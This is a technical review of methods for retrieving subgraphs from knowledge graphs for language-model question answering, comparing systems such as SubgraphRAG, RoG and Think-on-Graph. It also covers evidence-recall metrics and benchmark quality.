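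The program builds an approximate Steiner tree that connects all the matched triples, then looks at the nodes one edge outside it. For each one, it divides the cost of the connecting edge by the node's influence. It adds the node with the lowest ratio, provided that this ratio is below the total for the subgraph so far, and repeats the process until no neighbour qualifies. For a subgraph G, Wang and colleagues define that total as

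r(G) = sum over all edges in G of cost / (influence of one end + influence of the other)

Their stated aim is to make r(G) as small as possible while keeping all the matched nodes. But no term in the sum can be negative, so adding an edge can't reduce it and will normally increase it. The extension therefore works against the stated aim. The total is also the limit for new nodes, so the limit loosens as the subgraph grows. Their guarantee that the result is at most twice the optimum applies only to the initial tree. The extension is better understood as a rule of thumb that should be judged by its results.

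Wang and colleagues tested it by comparing the full system with a version that stopped at the Steiner tree. Both versions also gave the model passages of text. The questions came from two collections, one about novels and one about medicine. A language model graded each answer as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1). The table shows the average grades.

| Task | Novels, tree only | Novels, extended | Medicine, tree only | Medicine, extended |
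|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.621 | 0.628 |
| Complex reasoning | 0.465 | 0.467 | 0.633 | 0.665 |
| Summarising | 0.592 | 0.643 | 0.588 | 0.604 |
| Creative writing | 0.332 | 0.339 | 0.530 | 0.598 |

The extended subgraph did better in all eight comparisons, though often by very little. It helped most clearly in tasks that call for many facts. In the medical summaries, for example, the share of required points that the answers covered rose from 0.600 to 0.690. The extension barely helped on questions that ask for a single fact, like the kidney question. The passages may explain part of this, since a passage that mentions blood vessels can make up for a tree that doesn't reach them.

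Selection took little time. For the novels, generating all the subgraphs took 3.3 minutes, while the model took 98.9 minutes to write its answers.

AGRAG's graph contains some edges that a reader should never see as evidence. The program attaches every passage to an artificial node so that a connection always exists, and it gives each of these edges a cost of 10. Ordinary edges have a cost of at most 1, so the tree will rarely pass through the artificial node, but it still can. Two facts connected only through that node have no real connection, so a system that displays its subgraph needs to filter out these edges.

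### Trimming the subgraph with a trained model

Xu and colleagues address the opposite problem, that the Steiner-tree method still selects too much. They keep the method as a first step, then trim its output with a graph neural network, which scores each node partly from the nodes around it. For each training question, Llama 3.1 70B receives the selected subgraph and the correct answer, and writes a chain of reasoning from the question to the answer. If the question asks for the first Harry Potter novel, the chain might go through J.K. Rowling. The network learns to give high scores to nodes whose text resembles the chain. For a new question, it has no answer or chain and must predict which nodes would matter.

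The program keeps the highest-scoring nodes along with their immediate neighbours. On WebQSP, with a model that had no training for the task, the number of high-scoring nodes made a considerable difference:

| High-scoring nodes kept | Average tokens | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|
| No trimming | 2,577 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 497 | 43.0% |
| 6 | 699 | 45.3% |
| 10 | 1,121 | 47.9% |
| 15 | 1,547 | 49.1% |

With six nodes, the system matched the untrimmed score using 27 percent of the tokens, and the test took under 5 minutes instead of more than 17. With four nodes, it began to lose facts it needed. The best score in the table came from much lighter trimming, so a developer who wants the shortest evidence for a reader to check will give up some accuracy.

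The improvement was smaller when Xu and colleagues also trained the answering model. Their full system reached 76.3 percent on WebQSP, against 73.7 percent for a trained version of G-Retriever. When they switched both systems to another common type of graph neural network, G-Retriever led by 74.1 percent to 73.1 percent. GPT-4o checked 100 of the reasoning chains used for training and judged 87 faithful to the facts supplied.

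Keeping all the neighbours can leave unwanted nodes in the subgraph for questions like the one about Paris. If France scores highest, the program keeps the French franc along with the euro, because both are one edge away. And if the high-scoring nodes are far apart, their neighbourhoods may not touch, so trimming can break up the connected subgraph that the first step built.

Jin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering*, go further by using a language model to trim the subgraph. Their system, TalenT, first retrieves a subgraph using the Steiner-tree method with k set to 10, which gives an average of 31.75 nodes on WebQSP. A Llama 2 7B model trained for this purpose then reads that subgraph and lists the nodes it selects, 12.79 on average. A second copy, trained to answer questions, receives those nodes and the edges attached to them.

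The shorter list covered the correct answers about as well as the original subgraph. On average, it contained 67.8 percent of each question's correct answers, compared with 51.8 percent for a Steiner-tree subgraph of similar size, made by lowering k to 3. Trimming with the trained model also improved the final answers, raising Hit@1 to 76.97 percent from the 72.50 percent achieved when the answering model read the untrimmed subgraph. When an untrained Llama 2 chose the nodes, Hit@1 fell to 68.37 percent, lower than without trimming.

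TalenT drops the requirement that the final selection be connected, because Jin and colleagues regard many linking nodes as clutter. The program includes every edge from the earlier subgraph that touches a selected node. In the toy graph, if the model selected only Paris and the euro, the program would still include both edges that meet at France. But in a chain of three edges, if the model selected only the two end nodes, the program would drop the middle edge because it touches neither, and a reader could no longer follow the chain.

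The way Jin and colleagues trained the selecting model also makes its evidence harder to check. They rewarded it mainly for listing correct answers. For WebQSP, the other nodes in the subgraph, including any that link the question to the answer, counted one thousandth as much. A model trained this way learns to guess the answer and put it first, which is different from learning to find the facts that support it.

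The selecting model can also output names that were not in the subgraph it was given. Jin and colleagues keep these names because some are correct answers that Llama 2 learned in training. Including them raised the average share of correct answers in the list from 64.2 to 67.8 percent. In the prompt, each such name becomes a node with no edges. The name may match a real node elsewhere in the graph, but even then the program has retrieved no facts about it. A system that shows its evidence to readers would have to mark these names as coming from the model, or its guesses will look like names found in the graph.

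## Scoring facts one by one, predicting paths and letting the model explore

The Steiner-tree method selects a whole subgraph at once, so it can drop a needed fact because the penalty for including the route to it is too high. Other systems score each triple separately, predict the path from the question to the answer, or have a language model explore the graph step by step. These methods differ in how many model calls they need and how easily a reader can follow the evidence they return.

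### Scoring each triple separately

Li, Miao and Li (2024), in *Simple Is Effective*, present SubgraphRAG, which doesn't require the selected triples to be connected. Its inputs are the question, the seed entities and the triples in the surrounding part of the graph. It gives each triple t a probability p(t) of being relevant and treats these probabilities as independent. The probability of a particular subgraph S is then

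P(S) = (product of p(t) over the triples in S) × (product of 1 − p(t) over the triples left out)

For a question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, the triples might have these invented probabilities: 0.9 for (Paris, capital of, France), 0.8 for (France, currency, Euro), 0.3 for (Bern, capital of, Switzerland), 0.2 for (France, former currency, French franc) and 0.1 for (Switzerland, borders, France). The subgraph containing only the first two triples has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.36.

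The formula lets the program score all the triples in parallel and keep the K highest, so it never has to compare whole subgraphs. With K set to 2, it returns the two triples that answer the question. With K set to 3, it adds the triple about Bern, which shares no node with the others. Li and colleagues regard being able to return unconnected triples as an advantage, since requiring the subgraph to have a particular shape can exclude facts that the answer needs. Their default K is 100, which was 2.3 percent of the candidate triples on average.

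The scores come from a multilayer perceptron, a small and simple neural network. For each triple, its inputs are text embeddings of the question, subject, relation and object, and a list of numbers describing the triple's position relative to the seeds. The program embeds the graph's text in advance, so retrieval is fast and doesn't call a language model. On WebQSP, retrieval took 6 seconds, compared with 672 for G-Retriever, not counting the time needed to query the graph. Writing the answer takes one language model call.

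### Encoding distance from the seeds

Li and colleagues call the numbers that describe a triple's position its directional distance encoding. Each seed starts with a value of 1 and every other node with 0. In each forward round, a node's new value is the mean of the previous values of the nodes whose edges point to it, or 0 if no edges point to it.

In the toy graph, with Paris as the seed, France has incoming edges from Paris and Switzerland, so its value after round one is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The euro and the French franc each have a single incoming edge, from France, so both get 0.5 in round two. The encoding of a triple lists the values of its subject and then those of its object:

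| Triple | Subject at start, round 1, round 2 | Object at start, round 1, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (Paris, capital of, France) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| (France, currency, Euro) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| (France, former currency, French franc) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| (Switzerland, borders, France) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 |
| (Bern, capital of, Switzerland) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The full encoding also includes backward rounds, which follow the edges in reverse. These add only zeros here because no edge points to Paris. If the question named the euro instead, France would get 0.5 in the first backward round because one of its two outgoing edges leads to the euro. Paris would then get 0.5 in the second round.

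The encoding clearly separates the two "capital of" triples, whose relation text is identical. It can't separate the euro from the franc, because their rows are the same. The network has to distinguish them from the text, mainly from the difference between "currency" and "former currency". If an openly extracted graph used the relation "uses" for both, the network could tell them apart only by the names of the currencies.

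The round in which a value appears shows how far a node is from the seed, but the value shrinks as the node's incoming edges increase, so the signal is weakest around heavily connected nodes. In a full-sized graph, France might have thousands of incoming edges, and its value in round one would be close to zero.

Even so, the encoding improved retrieval, especially for questions that name several entities. Li and colleagues tested it on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of harder questions about Freebase, using GPT-4o to label as many as 20 relevant triples per question. For questions with several seeds, the network found 60.0 percent of the labeled triples using text alone, 71.8 percent when its input also identified the seed nodes, and 82.0 percent with the distance encoding. For questions with one seed, the figures were 77.7, 81.9 and 87.1 percent.

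### Learning from the wrong path

Training the network requires examples of relevant triples, but most question sets supply only the answers. Li and colleagues therefore label the triples on the shortest paths between the seeds and the answer as relevant, and all others as irrelevant. If the toy graph contained (Paris, metro fares in, Euro), that edge would be labeled relevant, and the two edges through France would be labeled irrelevant.

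Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025), in *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, found the same problem in Wikidata. One of their questions asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path runs through Gregory's child and grandchild to "saint". But Gregory was also a saint, so the shortest path is a single edge from him to "saint" that bypasses the grandchild. For questions that need four steps, only 13 percent of the triples on the shortest paths belonged to the correct evidence. Training SubgraphRAG on the correct subgraphs instead of the shortest paths raised the share of questions it answered correctly from 75.1 to 78.2 percent.

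### What a reader gets from a ranked list

A list of 100 triples contains far more than an answer needs, and much of it may be repetition. Li and colleagues give the example of a question about which languages people speak in the country containing the Nord-Ouest Department. They list ten retrieved triples, but three are enough to answer it. One places the department in Haiti, and the other two identify Haitian Creole and French as languages spoken there. Most of the rest restate these facts in reverse or under another relation name.

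Stronger models make this worse for the reader because they can benefit from longer lists. GPT-4o-mini found a correct answer to 62.0 percent of the questions in ComplexWebQuestions with 100 triples and 65.0 percent with 500, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse as the list grew. A developer who sets K for accuracy alone may therefore produce a list too long for people to want to read. The system can instead show just the triples the answer cites, but these may not connect to each other. The reader then can't tell whether the linking fact is missing from the graph or ranked just below the cutoff.

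### Predicting a sequence of relations

*Reasoning on Graphs* (2023) returns paths, which are easier to follow. In its method, RoG, a language model first reads the question and proposes relation paths, which are sequences of relations without the entities between them. For the running question, a good proposal is "capital of" followed by "currency". A program then starts at the seed and searches the graph for paths that match the sequence. It finds Paris → France → Euro, and the model answers from that path.

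If z stands for a relation path, q for the question and G for the graph, the probability of an answer a is

P(a | q, G) = sum over z of P(z | q) × P(a | q, z, G)

The first factor is the probability that the model proposes z, and the second is the probability that it gives the answer a after reading the paths that match z. In practice, the system uses only a few of the most probable relation paths. *STEM* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) puts the number of model calls at N + 1 for N relation paths.

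Because a relation path names no intermediate entities, the same path works for Bern and the Swiss franc, and it still works after someone corrects the currency in the graph. But the path must use relations that exist in the graph. Yu and colleagues give the example of asking which airport to fly into for Rome. A model might propose the relation "fly into", but the relation in Freebase is "nearby airports", so the search would find nothing. To reduce such failures, RoG fine-tunes the model on relation paths from the graph. These have usually been shortest paths, which have the faults described above. When Cattaneo and colleagues trained RoG on the correct paths, the share of its retrieved triples that were needed to answer the question rose from 10 to 24 percent.

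A reader can follow a path as an argument, for example that Paris is the capital of France and its currency is the euro. Paths work less well when a question has several conditions. For a question about Canadian winners of the Turing Award, one path might lead from Canada to Margaret Atwood and another from the award to Barbara Liskov. Both paths are correct, but Atwood didn't win the award and Liskov isn't Canadian. The paths support an answer only if they end at the same person. Cattaneo and colleagues found that path-based methods often fail on such questions because they search from each seed mostly independently.

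### Allowing only paths that exist

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (2024) has a language model write complete paths, including the entities, but allows only paths that exist in the graph. The program first collects the paths that start at the seeds and stores them in a trie, a tree in which paths with the same beginning share a branch. As the model writes, the program blocks every token that would not continue one of the stored paths. After "Paris, capital of", the only possible continuation is "France". After "France", the model can choose "currency" or "former currency", but it can't invent a relation.

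Every path therefore passes the existence check. The support and source checks are still necessary, because the tree also contains the path to the French franc and any wrongly extracted edges. The text the model writes outside the path is unconstrained, so its final answer may not match the path it produced.

The method uses a small model fine-tuned for the task, and developers must be able to control which tokens it can choose, so an online service that returns only finished text wouldn't work. Cattaneo and colleagues found that the method handled relations absent from the training questions much better than RoG did, as one would expect if the graph supplies the options.

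Building the tree is the main difficulty. The paper describes the method as efficient whatever the size of the graph, but Cattaneo and colleagues limited paths to two edges because longer ones were computationally impractical. This limit excludes the three-edge path to the status of Gregory's grandchild. The model could still write the one-edge path for the fact that Gregory is a saint, which would give the correct answer and pass the existence check but fail the support check.

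### Letting the model explore

An agent is a language model that chooses its next action after seeing the result of the last one. In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), the agent performs a beam search, which extends several paths at once and keeps only the N most promising. The model first identifies the seed entities. Each round then has these steps:

1. The program lists the relations attached to the last entity on each path.
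2. The model keeps the N extended paths whose relations seem most useful for the question.
3. The program follows those relations and lists the entities they lead to.
4. The model again keeps the N best paths.
5. The model judges whether it has enough information to answer, a step that *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) sets out in its account of the method.

With N set to 1, the first round on the toy graph leads from Paris to France. The model should judge that this isn't enough, because the path doesn't include a currency yet. In the second round, it chooses among "currency", "former currency" and "borders", reaches the euro and stops. If each decision takes one call, this search needs eight calls, with one for the seed, three for each round and one for the answer. Li and colleagues put the usual number at six to eight. Each call depends on the one before, so the system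 can't run them all in parallel.

Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 system, divides the question into smaller objectives before it explores. Here, these might be finding the country whose capital is Paris and then finding that country's currency. According to Yu and colleagues, the system remembers what it has found and reflects on its progress so that it can change its path. This flexibility makes it slow, and in their tests it took an average of 14.3 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 3.8 for RoG.

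The model's judgment about when to stop is a weak point. Cattaneo and colleagues found that Plan-on-Graph often stopped searching too early because the model wrongly judged that it had enough information. In the toy graph, the model might stop at France and answer "Euro" from memory, with no currency edge to support the answer.

Combining what the search finds is also difficult. *Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compared an agent that chose its own actions with an automatic search of the graph. The agent did better on most datasets, and with the automatic search, models often failed to combine triples from separate branches. Developers have also begun to train models for this work. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026) does so with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

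Agents return less evidence than most other methods. In Cattaneo and colleagues' tests, the agents Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph returned an average of 3.7 and 8.0 triples per question, respectively. Graph-Constrained Reasoning returned 6.5, RoG 72 and SubgraphRAG 200, the number the researchers had set for it.

An agent's short list of evidence can still mislead, because it leaves out most of what the model read. In a large graph, the node for France might have hundreds of relations, and the model would see their names before choosing "currency". It may also have followed other paths and abandoned them. A system can save all of this for an auditor, but the record is much longer than the cited evidence, and only a use test can show whether the uncited part affected the answer.

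### Exploring without a language model

Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues (2026), in *SeedER*, keep the step-by-step expansion but replace the language model's choices with a formula. The program finds seeds by matching names and comparing embeddings. It then scores each neighbour u that it can reach from a node v through a relation r:

score(u) = (sim(q, v) + sim(q, r) + sim(q, u)) / 3

Here sim(q, v) is the similarity between the question and v, and the other terms work the same way. If several edges lead to u, the program uses the highest score. It keeps the best neighbours, up to a fixed number, and repeats the process from them. For example, if the similarities were 0.8 for Paris, 0.6 for "capital of" and 0.1 for France, France would score 0.5. It would score only 0.1 on its own text, so this scoring is another way to keep a linking node that doesn't resemble the question.

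The result is a candidate graph of up to 500 nodes. A small graph neural network then selects and ranks up to 20 possible answers. Retrieval needs no language model calls. On 20 biomedical questions, it took an average of 67 milliseconds per question, compared with 607 milliseconds for three short calls to Llama 3.1 8B. The calls stood in for an agent, which would usually generate more text.

If the expansion misses an answer, later steps can't recover it. On the full set of biomedical questions, the candidate graphs contained an average of 88.4 percent of the correct answers, and the final lists contained 79.4 percent. Expansion therefore caused more than half of the loss.

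SeedER's output is poor evidence on its own because it consists of nodes without the path that leads to them. Shirzad and colleagues give the example of a question about drugs that treat Alzheimer's disease through the cholinergic pathway, a signalling system in the brain. The list might contain the drug donepezil but omit the gene and the pathway that connect it to the disease. A developer could look for a connecting path in the candidate graph afterwards. That path might well support the answer, but it wouldn't necessarily be why the network ranked donepezil highly.

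### Sketching the subgraph before searching for it

Yu and colleagues' system, STEM, first works out what the evidence should look like. A fine-tuned language model rewrites the question as simple statements with placeholders, such as "Paris is the capital of X" and "the currency of X is Y". A second model turns each statement into a triple, using relation names it learned from the graph. The two triples in this example share X, so they join into a small sketch of the expected subgraph.

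The program then matches this sketch to the graph, starting from the seed. At each step it compares the embedding of a sketched triple with those of the real triples around the current node. A real triple's score rises by 0.5 if the triple appears in a rough subgraph that a graph neural network predicted for the question. The program follows only the best match if the model predicts one answer, and every match above a threshold if the model predicts several.

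Because the same fact can be stored in different ways, the first model writes four versions of the statements. Yu and colleagues describe six calls in total: one to write the versions, four to translate them and one to write the answer. However, they count eight calls before the answer. Each WebQSP question took 5.8 seconds on average, well under half the time Plan-on-Graph took.

A reader can inspect the sketch to see how the system understood the question. If it contains "former currency", the reader can spot the error before the search begins. But the triple chosen to match the sketch can fit it only loosely. For a question about which European Union country has Brussels as its capital, the sketch placed the country inside the EU. The best available triple was (European Union, founders, Belgium). Its similarity was only 0.64, but the bonus raised its score to 1.14 and the program selected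 it. The answer, Belgium, was correct, although being a founder doesn't establish present membership. The United Kingdom signed the treaty that created the EU and left in 2020.

The program also ignores the direction of edges when matching them. This helps when a graph stores a relation in the opposite direction, but the program could confuse a person's parent with their child. In 7.3 percent of WebQSP questions, STEM retrieved the wrong subgraph and still gave the correct answer, which Yu and colleagues attribute largely to the model's memory.

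STEM also depends heavily on training for a particular graph. Yu and colleagues added about 215,000 questions to its training data, which a language model wrote from pieces of Freebase. Without these questions, STEM answered 67.0 percent of ComplexWebQuestions correctly, down from 74.1 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the system may not transfer to graphs it hasn't seen.

*Structure Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Factual Queries* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter match. Its system also turns the question into a small graph, but it accepts a subgraph only if its structure and node labels match exactly. If a question describes a disease by four conditions, all four must connect to the same disease. This avoids the mistake of joining Atwood's nationality to Liskov's award. When no exact match exists, the system falls back on the immediate neighbours of the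 entities in the question. These may satisfy only some of the conditions, so a reader needs to know which kind of result the system returned.

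## Measuring whether the subgraph contains the evidence the question needs

Developers usually judge a retriever by how often a model answers correctly after reading what it retrieved. That score depends on the model as well as the evidence. Cattaneo and colleagues gave two models the same 200 triples per question, retrieved by SubgraphRAG. GPT-4o-mini (2024) answered 61.6 percent of the questions correctly, and GPT-5-mini (2025) answered 78.2 percent. GPT-5-mini also answered 31.4 percent correctly with no graph, so some of its correct answers probably came from its training.

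A system can even score well without giving the model any triples. *UltRAG* (Georgiev, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5 turns the question into a graph query. A neural network runs the query and gives each entity a probability of being the answer, and GPT-5 then chooses from the 50 most likely. On the same benchmark, UltRAG answered 92.7 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3 percent for SubgraphRAG with GPT-5. But GPT-5 receives only the entities' names and probabilities. The network can also predict edges that are missing from the graph, so the graph may not contain facts that support the answer.

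Dammu, Naidu and Shah (2025) point out in *Dynamic-KGQA* that developers can't easily tell poor retrieval from poor reasoning without a record of the evidence each question needs. With such a record, developers can score the retrieved subgraph directly.

### Recall and precision on the toy graph

Let N be the set of triples a question needs and R the set that the program retrieved. Then

triple recall = |N ∩ R| / |N|

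triple precision = |N ∩ R| / |R|

where N ∩ R contains the triples in both sets and the bars mean "the number of". A third measure, answer-node recall, is the share of correct answers that appear as nodes in the retrieved subgraph.

For the question about the currency of the country whose capital is Paris, N contains (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, Euro). Four possible retrievals would score as follows:

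| Retrieved triples | Triple recall | Triple precision | Answer-node recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two needed triples | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1/1 |
| All five triples in the toy graph | 2/2 | 2/5 | 1/1 |
| (Paris, capital of, France) | 1/2 | 1/1 | 0/1 |
| (Paris, metro fares in, Euro) | 0/2 | 0/1 | 1/1 |

Finding the answer node isn't enough. In the last row, the subgraph includes the euro through the metro edge but contains neither of the facts the question needs.

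Exact matching can be too strict. If the graph also stores (France, capital, Paris), a retriever that returns this triple instead of (Paris, capital of, France) loses half its recall, even though both triples state the same fact. *VibeSearchBench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, uses a language model to judge whether the facts in the system's graph, alone or combined, establish each needed triple. This gives credit for equivalent facts, but the score depends on another model's judgment.

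### A benchmark that records the needed triples

Cattaneo and colleagues released their benchmark, Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Question Answering (GTSQA), in November 2025 and have since revised it. It contains 32,099 questions about facts in Wikidata, including 1,622 for testing.

A program samples a small connected piece of the graph. GPT-4.1 writes a question about it and lists the answer, the seed entities and the needed triples. It also writes a query in SPARQL, a standard query language for graphs. The program runs the query and keeps the question only if the results include the proposed answer and the matching facts include all the listed triples and seeds. Only 10 to 25 percent of the candidates enter the dataset. Another model rewords the surviving questions to sound more natural, and the researchers removed those that relied on facts no longer in Wikidata in July 2025.

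Every entity named in a test question must also be needed to determine the answer. One training question asks which instrument both Francis Lickerish and Yehonatan Geffen's child play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so the answer doesn't depend on Geffen's child. If the test set included such questions, a retriever's recall could drop because it omitted facts the answer didn't need.

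As a further check, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the needed triples for 1,630 candidate test questions and dropped the eight that it couldn't answer correctly twice. Human annotators then reviewed 150 test questions, two per question. In 92 percent of cases, both said the query fully or mostly matched the question, and in 73 percent, both said it fully matched. They never both reported a serious problem with the same question.

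The benchmark makes retrieval easier than it would be in practice. It supplies the seed entities and gives each question its own graph of up to 30,000 edges. The researchers trimmed these graphs, then restored any needed triples that had been lost. When Georgiev and colleagues tested SubgraphRAG with GPT-5 without this help, the share of correct answers fell from 84.3 to 71.8 percent on the same underlying graph, and to 58.6 percent on a much larger and more recent copy of Wikidata that the retriever had not been trained on.

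### What the retrievers found

GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers for all the methods in this table. "Hits" is the share of questions for which it gave at least one correct answer.

| Method | Hits | Triple recall | Triple precision | Answer-node recall | Average triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31.44% | – | – | – | – |
| Plan-on-Graph | 41.74% | 36.07% | 37.14% | 33.56% | 3.7 |
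| Think-on-Graph | 53.02% | 32.78% | 7.00% | 35.06% | 8.0 |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | 56.58% | 40.71% | 27.21% | 45.53% | 6.5 |
| Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) | 67.47% | 54.69% | 24.04% | 71.84% | 72 |
| SubgraphRAG | 78.24% | 79.09% | 1.29% | 84.36% | 200 |

Cattaneo and colleagues ran each method with its usual settings, without equalising subgraph size or the amount of computation. Graph-constrained Reasoning was limited to two edges, which put it at a disadvantage because 31 percent of the test questions need three or more steps. Different settings could therefore change the order of the methods in the table.

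SubgraphRAG had by far the lowest precision and the most correct answers. Test questions need about three triples on average, and its precision of 1.29 percent on 200 retrieved triples means that all but two or three were unnecessary. Multiplying precision by list length doesn't work for RoG, where it would give 17 needed triples, because RoG's lists vary in length and the short ones can have high precision, which raises the average precision.

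When Cattaneo and colleagues grouped the questions by the structure of their evidence, triple recall predicted accuracy much better than answer-node recall did. The correlation between triple recall and hits was 0.97 for GPT-5-mini. The test set may strengthen this relationship, because it includes only questions that a model could answer from the needed triples.

As in Li and colleagues' tests, stronger models benefited more from long lists. SubgraphRAG led RoG by 10.8 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, but by only 4.0 with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini's accuracy also kept improving as SubgraphRAG's list grew to 500 triples, while smaller models levelled off earlier.

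### How much irrelevant triples matter

In the GTSQA comparison, recall and precision both vary across retrievers. Canedo (2026) separated their effects in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* by building subgraphs from known correct queries instead of using a retriever. The study used 125 questions about Wikidata and scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer.

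On 77 questions, six models scored an average of 0.752 when they received only the triples on the path to the answer. The average was 0.737 when nearby facts brought the total to 25 triples and 0.730 when they brought it to 50, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. A separate experiment found no measurable change between 50 and 200 triples.

Canedo also kept the answer path and the total of 50 triples fixed, but replaced the other triples with facts from an unrelated question. The score went from 0.579 to 0.583, so unrelated filler was no worse than related filler. Canedo describes this change as reducing precision from 1.00 to 0.51, but counts any fact from the question's own neighbourhood as relevant. By the definition used here, precision stayed the same, because the numbers of needed and retrieved triples did not change.

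Losing the evidence had a much larger effect. When Canedo replaced the whole subgraph with one from another question and told the models to use only the supplied facts, the score fell to 0.005. The study compared complete answer paths with none, so it doesn't show how much the score drops when a model receives two of three needed triples.

Irrelevant triples may still affect citations. As Canedo added unrelated facts, the share of cited triples that matched something in the supplied subgraph fell from 0.914 to 0.888. Canedo attributes this to the models citing irrelevant triples more often. But an irrelevant triple in the subgraph would still count as a match, so it is more likely that the models invented or garbled more citations.

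### Separating the model's evidence from the reader's

One GTSQA question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country that is home to the Nauru reed warbler. Finding the answer, Margaret Hendrie, requires three triples, which link the bird to Nauru, Nauru to its anthem, and the anthem to its lyricist. SubgraphRAG ranked these triples fifth, eighth and ninth in its list of 200, and GPT-5-mini answered correctly. Plan-on-Graph retrieved only the triple linking the bird to Nauru and then stopped. Its precision was 100 percent, but its recall was 33 percent and the final answer was wrong.

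SubgraphRAG's list works better for the model, but a reader who spent ten seconds on each triple would need more than half an hour to check it. Shortening the list for the reader could remove triples the model needs.

The solution is to keep the retrieved subgraph separate from the cited evidence. A developer can retrieve a large subgraph, have the model cite only the few triples that support its answer, and then calculate recall and precision for the cited triples too. In the Nauru example, citing all three triples would score 100 percent on both. If the model cited only the triple linking the anthem to Hendrie, precision would still be 100 percent, but recall would be 33 percent, and the reader would have no evidence that this was the right anthem.

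The model can't properly cite a triple it never received. SubgraphRAG's average recall of 79 percent could mean that it retrieved all the evidence for about four questions in five, or that it missed some for most questions. The share of questions with every needed triple would be more useful to anyone who wants to check answers.

### Right answers reached by the wrong path

These measures also reveal the harm of training retrievers on shortest paths. For the question about the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild, a retriever could return only the edge from Gregory himself to "saint." Its answer-node recall would be 100 percent because "saint" is the right answer, but its triple recall would be zero because the edge is about the wrong person.

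*Weak-to-Strong GraphRAG* (2025) gives another example, a question about which countries border Spain. A path from Spain through the euro to Portugal reaches a correct answer, but it shows only that the two countries share a currency. Shortest paths can also leave out evidence. For a question about how many spirits are associated with tequila, the retriever has to find every fact that contributes to the count.

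The problem gets worse as questions need more steps, partly because there are more paths of the same length. Cattaneo and colleagues measured how far the shortest paths overlapped with the needed triples:

| Steps to the answer | Needed triples | Triples on shortest paths | Needed triples that are on shortest paths | Shortest-path triples that are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 100.0% | 91.0% |
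| 2 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 54.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 100.4 | 27.5% | 13.3% |

For four-step questions, a retriever trained on shortest paths learns from about 100 triples, most of them irrelevant, and its training data omits 72 percent of the triples it should find. These figures somewhat overstate the harm, because some shortcuts are valid. For example, one question is which country the village of Nieuw-Weerdinge is in. The recorded evidence goes through the municipality of Emmen, but a direct edge from the village to the Netherlands works as well.

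Training on the needed triples improved all three retrievers tested. Triple recall rose from 46.4 to 54.7 percent for RoG and from 75.4 to 79.1 percent for SubgraphRAG, and hits rose by about three points for both. Hits rose more for an older path-based retriever, from 45.3 to 51.8 percent, although its precision fell slightly.

Developers whose questions lack recorded evidence can use a model to identify useful paths instead. *Learning Efficient and Generalizable Graph Retriever for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2025) has a language model choose the training paths that fit the meaning of the question. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward on Path*, consider this kind of labelling too costly and instead train a small model to score paths. The model learns which paths to an answer are more useful and penalises paths that also lead to wrong answers. They report F1 scores at least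 2.6 percent higher than those of methods that treat every path to an answer as correct. The penalty should help with the Spain example, because the path through the euro also leads to Finland. It wouldn't be enough for the Gregory example, because the edge for his own status leads only to "saint".

### Questions that name three or more entities

All the methods did poorly on questions with three or more seed entities, even when the answer was one step from each. One such question is which genre the painter Johan Georg Schwartze shares with Alexander Ivanov's painting in the Russian Museum. The answer is landscape art. The evidence is four triples, one for Schwartze's genre and three for the painting's creator, museum and genre.

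Graph-constrained Reasoning returned only two paths, which led from Schwartze to landscape art and portraiture. The model could not tell from them which genre the painting shared. Plan-on-Graph searched from all three seeds but never found the painting that connects Ivanov to the museum. SubgraphRAG found the painting but missed its genre. All three subgraphs contained the answer node, landscape art, so their answer-node recall was 100 percent, yet all three led to wrong answers. RoG retrieved all four needed triples, along with about 65 others, and GPT-5-mini answered correctly.

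Cattaneo and colleagues attribute SubgraphRAG's failure to a lack of suitable training examples. The retriever had to find a painting that met two conditions and then find its genre, and fewer than 1 percent of the training questions have that form. A developer whose users ask such questions should measure recall on them separately, because the overall average can be high even when recall on these questions is low.

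### Faults in older benchmarks

Much of the research on subgraph retrieval relies on the Freebase question sets WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples from both by hand in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*. They judged 52 percent of 100 WebQSP examples and 49.3 percent of 300 ComplexWebQuestions examples to be correct. Across 16 datasets, the average was 57 percent.

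Some answers are wrong, such as WebQSP's "2005" for a question about where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others are out of date, such as one that names Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Some questions are too vague to have one answer, such as what George Wilson does for a living, since several people and fictional characters have that name. Exact matching also adds errors. The expected answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so "Australian dollar" counts as wrong.

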